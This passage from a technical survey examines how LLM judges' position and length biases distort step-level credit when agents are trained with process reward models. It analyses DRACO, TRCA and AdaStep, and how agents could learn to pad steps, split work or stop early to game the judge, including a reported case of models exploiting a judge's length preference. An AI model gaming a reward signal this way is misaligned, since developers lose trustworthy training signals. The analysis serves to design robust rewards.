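If scores change between the first two versions, the number of steps or the distance between them probably matters. If scores change between the last two versions, that suggests the amount of tool output matters. The third version needs a judge with a window of about 256,000 tokens.

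The log's format can affect accuracy more than any of the above. Bakish and colleagues put consecutive steps by the same agent under one heading, without changing their text. On the Who&When runs of up to 10 steps, this raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%, but Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. It is worth checking that a judge can identify where each step begins and ends before attributing its mistakes to length.

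### How long the training runs were

The same question applies even more clearly to process reward models, because their training data cover a definite range of lengths. The ideal test would train a model on agent runs up to some length and evaluate it on longer ones, but nobody seems to have published one.

Fan and colleagues nearly had the data to test a judge on longer runs than it was tuned on. They trained a judge on 800 of their 1,000 labelled runs, which raised its per-step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. They did not reserve the longest runs for the test, so the result applies to new runs of similar length to those used in training. The judge had also trained on some of the test tasks, unless the split kept all five runs of each task together.

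*LongRM* (2025), which treats length as a number of tokens, found that existing reward models work only on short contexts and introduced a multi-stage training method to make them work on longer ones. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat models with around 70 billion parameters and matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of long inputs, without losing accuracy on short ones. However, the benchmark compares single responses to a long context. Wang and colleagues point out that it includes no tool use or multi-turn runs, so it doesn't test whether the model would score step 50 of a run as accurately as step 5.

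An agent's run and the judge's input can differ greatly in length. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a process reward model for coding runs of tens to hundreds of steps, with a memory that keeps important evidence when the history exceeds the context budget. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method for locating errors processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, however long the run. A fixed limit like this keeps the model's input on long runs no longer than it was during tuning, but it may introduce a truncation effect.

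Memory on the training hardware also limits the length of runs a judge can handle. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a model that judges from a video recording whether an agent succeeded. The model was less effective on very long runs in which the agent explored a lot. The main obstacle was the token budget, because training with more frames, higher resolution and longer reasoning together could exhaust the available memory.

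Murugaboopathy and colleagues came closest to testing beyond the tuning range when they applied a correction based on early steps to late ones, but they used mathematical solutions of only a few steps each.

### Holding out the longest runs

A developer can run the missing test with ordinary data, provided that some long runs stay out of the tuning process from the beginning:

1. Record the length of every labelled run in both steps and tokens. Set aside the longest fifth, keeping all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split.
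2. Set aside a random sample of shorter runs too. Without it, the comparison would be between short runs the developer has tuned on and long runs that are new, and ordinary overfitting would look like an effect of length.
3. Tune the judge on what remains. Fix the prompt, the model version, the rubric and any correction before looking at the held-out runs.
4. Score the held-out runs. Report accuracy, signed bias and the gap between the judge's average scores for sound and flawed steps, each by run length and by position in the run.
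5. Choose the largest acceptable bias in advance, and find the greatest length at which the judge stays within it.
6. Beyond that length, leave the step scores blank and rely on the run's outcome.

The grid in step 4 can also suggest why the judge drifts. Here is an invented one, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Run length | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
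| 40 steps | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| 80 steps | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

This judge's bias around step 20 is the same whether the run ends there or continues to step 40, and its bias around step 40 is about the same in 40-step and 80-step runs. The bias follows the step number, which suggests that it depends on the amount of preceding text. If the bias were the same in the last fifth of every run, regardless of length, the cause would more likely be something about how runs end.

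For step 5, a reasonable rule is to accept a length only if every cell in its row, and in the rows for shorter runs, satisfies

$$|b| + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(b) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable bias and the standard error is clustered by task. With $\delta = 0.1$, the 80-step runs fail whatever their standard error. The 40-step runs pass if the standard error in their last fifth is at most about 0.015. Including the standard error means that a length with too few labelled steps fails automatically, which is the safe result. The judge should also pass a minimum for the gap between sound and flawed steps, such as half the gap on short runs, because a judge that gives every step the same average score can have no overall bias and still be useless.

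A judge with the prefix view gets the same input for step 30 whether the run ends at step 40 or step 80, so when a run exceeds the limit, the developer can keep the scores up to the limit and drop only the later ones. A judge with the hindsight view reads the whole run before scoring any step, so the developer should drop all the step scores for a run that exceeds the limit.

The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. If each cell needs 225 to 2,000 labelled steps, as in the position test, a grid of three lengths and five positions needs about 3,400 to 30,000 labels. *AgentProcessBench* has 8,509 in total. A developer with a smaller budget can use fewer cells and label only a sample of steps from each long run, which spreads the labels over more tasks. Inserting the same sound and flawed steps into short and long runs takes even less labelling and would reveal a large drift, but only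 for the kinds of step inserted.

The developer also has to update the limit when the agent changes. If training lengthens the agent's runs from 40 steps to 100, most of them may fall outside the tested range even though the judge hasn't changed. The developer should track the share of runs beyond the limit and, when it grows, repeat the test on newly labelled long runs.

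## Turning step scores into training credit without amplifying their errors

Any bias that remains after the earlier checks reaches the agent through the advantage $A_t$. The developer has to decide which average to subtract from the scores, whether to add up the scores along the run, and how much weight to give a long step, and each decision can shrink or amplify the bias.

### How a drift in scores becomes credit

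Suppose that a judge of agent runs drifts as much as GPT-5-mini did on mathematics in LUCID, while the true quality of the steps stays the same throughout. In a 60-step run, each fifth has 12 steps, so the average score is 79.3%. Subtracting that average turns the drift into credit:

| Part of the run | Steps passed by the judge | Credit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 92.4% | +13.1 |
| Second | 88.3% | +9.0 |
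| Third | 82.0% | +2.7 |
| Fourth | 74.1% | −5.2 |
| Last fifth | 59.9% | −19.4 |

Equally good steps now differ by up to 32.5 points of credit. Averaging over more runs won't remove this difference, because every run has the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues used a similar conversion when they trained agents on a decision model's scores:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

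Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome advantage of run $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all actions in the group of eight runs, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The formula does not correct for position. The judge, JEV, scored useful actions 0.36 higher than useless ones. If its scores drifted like GPT-5-mini's, a useful action at the end of a run would score about 0.47 and a useless one at the start about 0.43, so the drift would cancel nearly all of the difference.

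The step scores matter most when every run in a group fails, because the outcome advantages are then all zero. Such groups are common early in training. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled runs from a small model on several agent tasks and found that 96.5% of the runs failed and 85.6% of the groups had no successful run. In those groups, a biased judge would supply the whole training signal.

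### When the drift cancels and when it doesn't

An offset that depends only on position does less harm than the table suggests. Suppose that at step 55 the agent edits a file 70% of the time and runs a test 30% of the time, and that either choice loses 0.194 for being late. Each update makes the chosen action less likely. Over many visits to the same point, these updates cancel, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In general, for any offset $b$ that depends on the history but not on the action,

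$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\, b(h_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = b(h_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0$$

The offset still adds noise. An agent rarely returns to exactly the same history, so in any one batch the updates push it towards the actions it took early in a run and away from those it took late.

The judge's bias does not cancel when it depends on which step the agent chooses. In the last fifth of the mathematics solutions, GPT-5-mini's bias was −12.0 points for setup steps and −34.4 for computation steps. If an agent could choose between a setup step and an equally good computation step, and the judge had these biases, training would favour the setup step by about 22 points.

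Ending the run is also a choice. Many algorithms credit an action with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. Suppose that the drift depends on the step number and that the developer subtracts 79.3% from every score. If the agent carries on from step 37 to step 60, the last two fifths add

$$12 \times (-0.052 - 0.194) \approx -2.95$$

This is about 15 times the largest offset on any single step. The agent can avoid the loss by stopping at step 36, whether or not it has finished the task. A reward of 1 for success would not make up for the loss. The incentive to stop would weaken as shorter runs raised the average, but by then the agent might have learned to give up. A judge that becomes more lenient over a run would instead give the agent an incentive to keep going.

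### Comparing steps at the same position

The direct remedy is to subtract the average score at the same position across the $G$ runs in the group:

$$A_{i,t} = s_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} s_{j,t}$$

If each score is the step's quality plus an offset that depends only on $t$, the offset appears in both terms and cancels. This also removes any real tendency for steps to get worse over the run, but that does no harm because the agent needs to know which choice is better at a given point.

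The method works when runs are equally long, but agent runs rarely are. Suppose one run ends at step 20 and another at step 60, their 20th steps are equally good, and the judge's bias depends on the fraction of the run completed. Step 20 is in the last fifth of the short run, where the judge passes 59.9% of steps, and in the second fifth of the long run, where it passes 88.3%. The average is 74.1%, so the short run's step gets −14.2 points and the long run's step gets +14.2.

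Comparing steps in the same fifth of their runs would fix this, but it fails if the bias depends on the step number. If a judge's bias is −0.04 at the end of 20-step runs and −0.15 at the end of 80-step runs, comparing their last steps would give the short run an unearned +0.055 and the long run an unearned −0.055. The test on held-out long runs can indicate whether to use relative position or step number.

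Late in a long run, there may also be few other runs that lasted long enough to compare with. If only one of eight attempts reaches step 50, its centred score there is zero whatever the agent does. If two reach it, both may be struggling, and a mediocre step in one looks good beside a bad step in the other. A developer with enough labelled steps can instead measure the judge's signed bias at each position and subtract it, which doesn't require runs of equal length.

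None of these subtractions removes a bias that differs between kinds of step at the same position, or restores a judge's ability to tell good late steps from bad ones.

### Adding, averaging or taking the lowest score

Some methods combine the step scores into one score for the run and use it like an outcome reward. Suppose a run has ten steps that score 0.6 each, and the agent adds five filler steps that score 0.3:

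| Rule | Ten steps | With five filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The sum rewards the filler because every score is above zero. If the developer first subtracts 0.5 from each score, the filler lowers the sum from 1.0 to 0. Whether a sum encourages padding therefore depends on where zero is on the scale, and a judge that is slightly too lenient can turn the penalty for filler into a reward.

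The mean removes the reward for weak filler, but filler that scores above the run's average still raises the mean. The mean can also favour giving up early. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of any agent but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before it could make more mistakes. A single error also has little effect on the mean of a long run. If step 14 of a 60-step run scores 0 instead of 0.6, the mean falls by only 0.01.

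The minimum would reflect that error in full, as it would any false alarm, and longer runs have more chances of a false alarm. If the judge gets stricter as the run goes on, the lowest score would usually come from the end of the run, however good the steps there were.

If all the runs in a group have the same length, a drift has the same average effect on each, and comparing the runs removes it. With unequal lengths, each rule turns the drift into a preference for short or long runs.

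Fan and colleagues provide some evidence on how to combine step scores, though they used the scores to choose between finished runs rather than for training. A judge scored the steps of eight attempts at each GAIA research question. One rule picked the attempt with the most positive steps, and another picked the attempt with the highest share of positive steps. A third rule, included for comparison, ignored the step scores and picked the first attempt that the judge predicted would succeed.

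| Judge | Number of positive steps | Share of positive steps | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 41.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 45.3% | 49.1% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7% | 45.3% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 50.9% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 49.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |

The share did better than the number for all five judges. The gaps are small, two to four tasks assuming there were 53 tasks in total, and the five comparisons aren't independent because they use the same tasks.

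Run length is a plausible explanation. In the benchmark's labelled GAIA runs, failed attempts averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. The human labels imply about 2.1 positive steps per failed run and 3.2 per successful one. The shares of positive steps differed more, at 27% and 81%. When positive steps are counted, a long failed run has more chances to match a short successful one, especially if the judge is lenient.

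For the two Qwen judges, the share of positive steps predicted the outcome better than the judges' direct predictions did. The other three judges did better when they predicted the outcome directly, so combining step scores well doesn't guarantee that they are more useful than a verdict on the whole run.

### Why a long step has more weight

A step's advantage applies to every token the agent wrote in it, so a long step has more influence than a short one with the same advantage. We can measure this influence by the step's total push, $n_j a_j$, where $n_j is the number of tokens in the step and $a_j$ is the advantage of each. For example, a 900-token step has three times the total push of a 300-token step if their advantages are equal. Total push is only a rough guide to how much the model changes, since the gradient also differs between tokens.

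A correct policy-gradient update also has this extra weight, but the weight compounds a judge's preference for wordy steps. Suppose a 300-token step has an advantage of +0.1, and the judge adds 0.05 each time a step's length doubles. If the agent pads the step to 1,200 tokens, the advantage rises to +0.2 and the total push (advantage times tokens) rises from 30 to 240, an eightfold increase for four times the length.

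Many training programs also average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, as Gandhi and colleagues did for DRACO. This gives more influence to runs in which the agent itself wrote more text.

### DRACO: dividing a fixed amount of credit

DRACO prevents a step's length from increasing its share of the credit. Its judge passes or fails the finished run on each criterion of a rubric and cites the steps responsible. The run's reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their total. Comparing this reward with the rewards of other attempts gives the run's advantage $A_i$.

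The program then calculates the quality $Q_j$ of each step as the share of the criteria citing it that passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. If $A_i$ is positive or zero, the weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, so good steps receive most of the credit. If $A_i$ is negative, the weight is $1 - Q_j$, so bad steps receive most of the blame. Each token in step $j$ gets the advantage

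$$a_j = A_i \cdot \frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in all the steps. Multiplying by $n_j$ gives the step's total push, which is a share $w_j / \sum_k w_k$ of the run's total. That total is $A_i N$, the same as with uniform credit.

Gandhi and colleagues trace this through a logged run of seven steps:

| Step | Criteria passed | Criteria failed | Quality | Share of credit |
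|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 7.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (average) | 14.3% |

The run failed three of its five criteria but still received positive credit because the other attempts did worse. Steps 1 and 2 got the largest shares because of a single broad criterion that cited six steps. Evidence this limited is normal for DRACO, where the median step has one citation.

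**Position bias.** Even with the total fixed, a judge whose scores drift with position can divide it wrongly. If $Q_j$ fell along the run like the rates in the first table, the first fifth of a run with a positive advantage would get 23% of the credit and the last fifth 15%. In a run with a negative advantage, the weights would be 1 minus those rates, so the first fifth would get 7% of the blame and the last fifth 39%, a more than fivefold difference between equally good steps. The judge fails few early steps, so even a modest increase in late failures multiplies the late steps' share of the blame.

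If truncation leaves the judge with only the last 30 steps of the invented 60-step run, it can't cite the first 30. Those steps all get the average quality, so step 14, where the agent misread the file, gets 1/60 of the blame, the same as each sensible step before it. This is better than a default quality of 0 or 1, but half of the blame still goes to steps the judge never saw.

Padding a step increases $N$ without increasing the step's share. If the agent pads one of ten 300-token steps to 900 tokens, $N$ rises from 3,000 to 3,600, and every step in the run has 20% more effect on the update relative to other runs. Because of the division by $n_j$, each token of a 900-token mistake also gets a third of the penalty it would get in a 300-token mistake, so the update favours long mistakes over short ones and short good steps over long ones.

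Gandhi and colleagues point out that splitting a step changes every step's share of the credit. If the agent splits one of ten equally weighted steps in two and both halves keep the full weight, that work's share rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. They consider this harmless because the environment defines a step as one block of code. But the agent decides how many blocks to write, so it could learn to divide its work more finely.

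Gandhi and colleagues tested DRACO on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The judge was GPT-5.4. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, completed these shares of tasks:

| Rubric | Test set | Uniform credit | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for each task | Normal | 82.1% | 85.3% |
| Written for each task | Challenge | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| Same for all tasks | Normal | 81.1% | 81.9% |
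| Same for all tasks | Challenge | 60.5% | 59.4% |

The task-specific rubrics probably helped because they produced more mixed verdicts. If a run passes every criterion, all its steps get equal weight. Steps got equal weight in 76.4% of runs with the shared rubric and 48.1% with the task-specific ones.

A gain of 3.2 points on the normal set amounts to about five of its 168 tasks. The repeated evaluations used the same trained agents, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that a better agent doesn't prove that the credit reached the right steps.

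In another version, the agent's own model replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, and success on the normal set was 81.1% instead of 85.3%. When that model rescored the criteria GPT-5.4 had judged, it passed 30.4% of those GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. During training, a pass counted only if three separate calls agreed, which was meant to offset this leniency. Leniency may still explain part of the lower success rate, but the model also wrote different rubrics.

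### TRCA: credit only for newly met criteria

TRCA instead addresses padding by limiting how often a rule can add credit. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each environment. Five detect useful new evidence, five detect progress on the task, and five detect invalid actions. During training, a program checks these rules after each step. No judge reads the run, so a judge's preference for late or wordy steps can't affect the checks.

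The main part, the Breakthrough reward, pays for a criterion only the first time the agent meets it. The program keeps a running total

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{c} \frac{r_c}{M_c} \times (\text{criteria in category } c \text{ met by step } t)$$

where $c$ is evidence or execution, $r_c$ is the category's budget and $M_c$ is its number of criteria. The reward for step $t$ is the increase $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$. Over a whole run, these increases add up to $\Phi_T$, which can't exceed the two budgets combined, whether the run has 10 steps or 200. This matters because TRCA credits each action with later rewards too, so an unlimited reward could pay the agent to keep going.

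The other part, the Foundational reward, can pay for the same criterion repeatedly and also subtracts points for invalid actions. The combined reward is

$$r_t = (1 - \lambda)\, r_t^{\text{F}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{B}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.8. The cap therefore applies to only one of the two terms. Suppose each criterion is worth 0.2 and the agent meets one of them at 20 different steps. The Breakthrough term pays 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in total, while the Foundational term pays 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 each time, or 0.80. The rules prevent some of this, since evidence should be new and a repeated action with no effect counts as invalid.

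Removing the Foundational term would make the cap complete, but Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered the agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%. Repeated feedback apparently helps somewhat, even if it can encourage padding.

With both terms, a Qwen2.5-1.5B agent succeeded on 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. GraphGPO, which links runs through their shared states, reached 91.7% and 75.5%. The 0.3-point lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is well within the variation between training runs, but the 2.9-point lead on WebShop is clearer.

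Rewarding progress only once also creates a position effect. In the mug example, a rule that checked only whether the mug was in the cabinet would reward placing it there cold at step 6 but not placing it there hot at step 12. $\Phi_t$ also never falls, so the Breakthrough term doesn't penalise an agent for undoing its progress.

A developer could apply the same cap to a judge's verdicts when a program can't check the criteria. The cap would limit the total reward for padding but could give credit to the wrong step. A judge that wrongly marks an unmet criterion as met 2% of the time will probably do so at least once in 60 steps. The wrongly marked step then gets the credit instead of the step that really meets the criterion.

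### AdaStep: shrinking unreliable credit

The results that GiGPO compares at a shared state also depend on what the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two shopping runs in which the agent made the same correct click. It finished one in 8 steps, but in the other it went back and browsed more pages, finishing in 23. Because GiGPO discounts later rewards, it gave the click an advantage of 3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

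AdaStep keeps the run's outcome advantage and multiplies the step-level part by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$A = A^{\text{out}} + w(s)\,A^{\text{step}}, \qquad w(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid s,a)]}$$

Here $s$ is the shared state, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$, and $R$ is a run's actual return. The numerator measures how much the return depends on the choice of action. The second term in the denominator measures how much the return varies after the same action. If later events account for most of the variation, the weight is small.

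In the shopping example, AdaStep changed the correct click's advantage to 1.07 in the shorter run and 0.35 in the longer one, which implies a weight of about 0.15 and an outcome advantage of about 0.67. The click no longer gets a penalty in the longer run, but it still gets about three times as much credit in the shorter one.

AdaStep beat GiGPO with all three agent models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 9.4 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, success on WebShop rose from 77.6% to 82.4%.

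These experiments calculated credit from the final results of runs, without a judge. The same weight could shrink the noise in a judge's scores, but it would preserve much of a consistent bias. Suppose two equally good actions occur equally often in a state, and the judge gives the wordy one 0.8 on average and the terse one 0.6. The variance between them is 0.01. If scores for the same action have a variance of 0.0025, the weight is 0.01 / 0.0125 = 0.8. AdaStep would keep 80% of the judge's preference for wordiness, just as it would for a real difference in quality. It could help more with a position effect if runs reached the same state at different steps, because the drift would make scores for the same action vary and so lower the weight.

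Calculating the weight also requires repeated observations. Unless a state has at least two actions with two results each, AdaStep uses a weight of 1, so the credit with the least evidence keeps its full strength. Wang and colleagues chose this default because it worked best, with 82.4% success on WebShop compared with 80.1% for a weight of 0. In a long software task, where two runs rarely reach the same state, the default would apply almost everywhere.

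Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, had already proposed a more cautious version. They set the weight to 0 when a state has fewer than two different actions to compare, and they move the average return of a rarely tried action towards the state's average:

$$\tilde{\mu}_a = \frac{n_a \bar{R}_a + \kappa\,\mu_s}{n_a + \kappa}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the agent tried the action, $\bar{R}_a$ is its average return, $\mu_s$ is the average return in that state, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the paper's example, one action succeeds in six of seven attempts and another in its only attempt. With $\kappa = 2$ and no discounting, the adjustment reduces the lead of the action tried only once from 0.14 to 0.06. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. Like AdaStep, it corrects for noise,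 but if a judge always favoured the same kind of action, more observations would only make that preference look more reliable.

### What happened when agents trained on the scores

The choice of question made a large difference when Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores in training. They trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B agent with each combination of question and view, and compared the results with published figures for GRPO, which used only the outcome:

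| Source of step scores | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix view, "Will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix view, "Did the action help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run, "Will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run, "Did the action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When the judge saw the whole run, asking whether the action helped worked better than asking about success in both environments. Scores from the success question barely differed between actions in the same run, and on ALFWorld the agent trained on them did worse than the published GRPO result. When the judge saw only the prefix, the choice of question hardly mattered.

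The question also affected how directly the agents worked. With the whole run visible, the agent trained on whether its actions helped completed 50.7% of WebShop tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% for the agent trained on the success question. Their final success rates differed by only about three points. The low scores for useless actions may have discouraged the agent from taking them.

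These runs had at most 30 actions on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, so any drift over longer runs would not appear in the results. Each figure is the average of three evaluations of one trained agent, so it does not reflect variation between training runs.

There is more direct evidence that training can exploit a judge's length effect, but it comes from single responses. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write how-to instructions. An 8-billion-parameter judge looked for any mistake or omission that would stop the reader from achieving the goal. The team specified the number of instructions and added a reward for staying close to a reference answer's length. Outputs stayed near that length, and the models' scores rose by 10 to 13 points.

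Without the length reward, the outputs grew to as much as 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length, depending on the model, and their scores appeared to rise substantially. Chang and colleagues attribute these gains to the models exploiting the judge's preference for length. Some of the improvement may have been real, since answers often left out times and quantities, and longer answers have room to include them.

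The judge had looked balanced before training, agreeing with the human majority on 79.6% of the flawed answers and 81.4% of the sound ones. But training changes the answers the judge receives and favours whatever kind the judge overrates. A developer should therefore track the length of steps and runs during training and have people label a fresh sample if either grows.

None of these training experiments isolates the harm caused by position bias. Liu and colleagues changed what the judge was asked and what it could see, which affects much more than any drift in its scores. The other agent experiments compare whole methods or remove components that do several things at once.

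A direct test could take rule-based step scores such as TRCA's, which involve no judge, and add the drift from the first table to them. One set of agents would train on the original scores, another on the drifting scores, and a third on the drifting scores after centring by position. Comparing the agents' success rates and run lengths over several training runs would show how much harm the drift does and how much of it the centring prevents.
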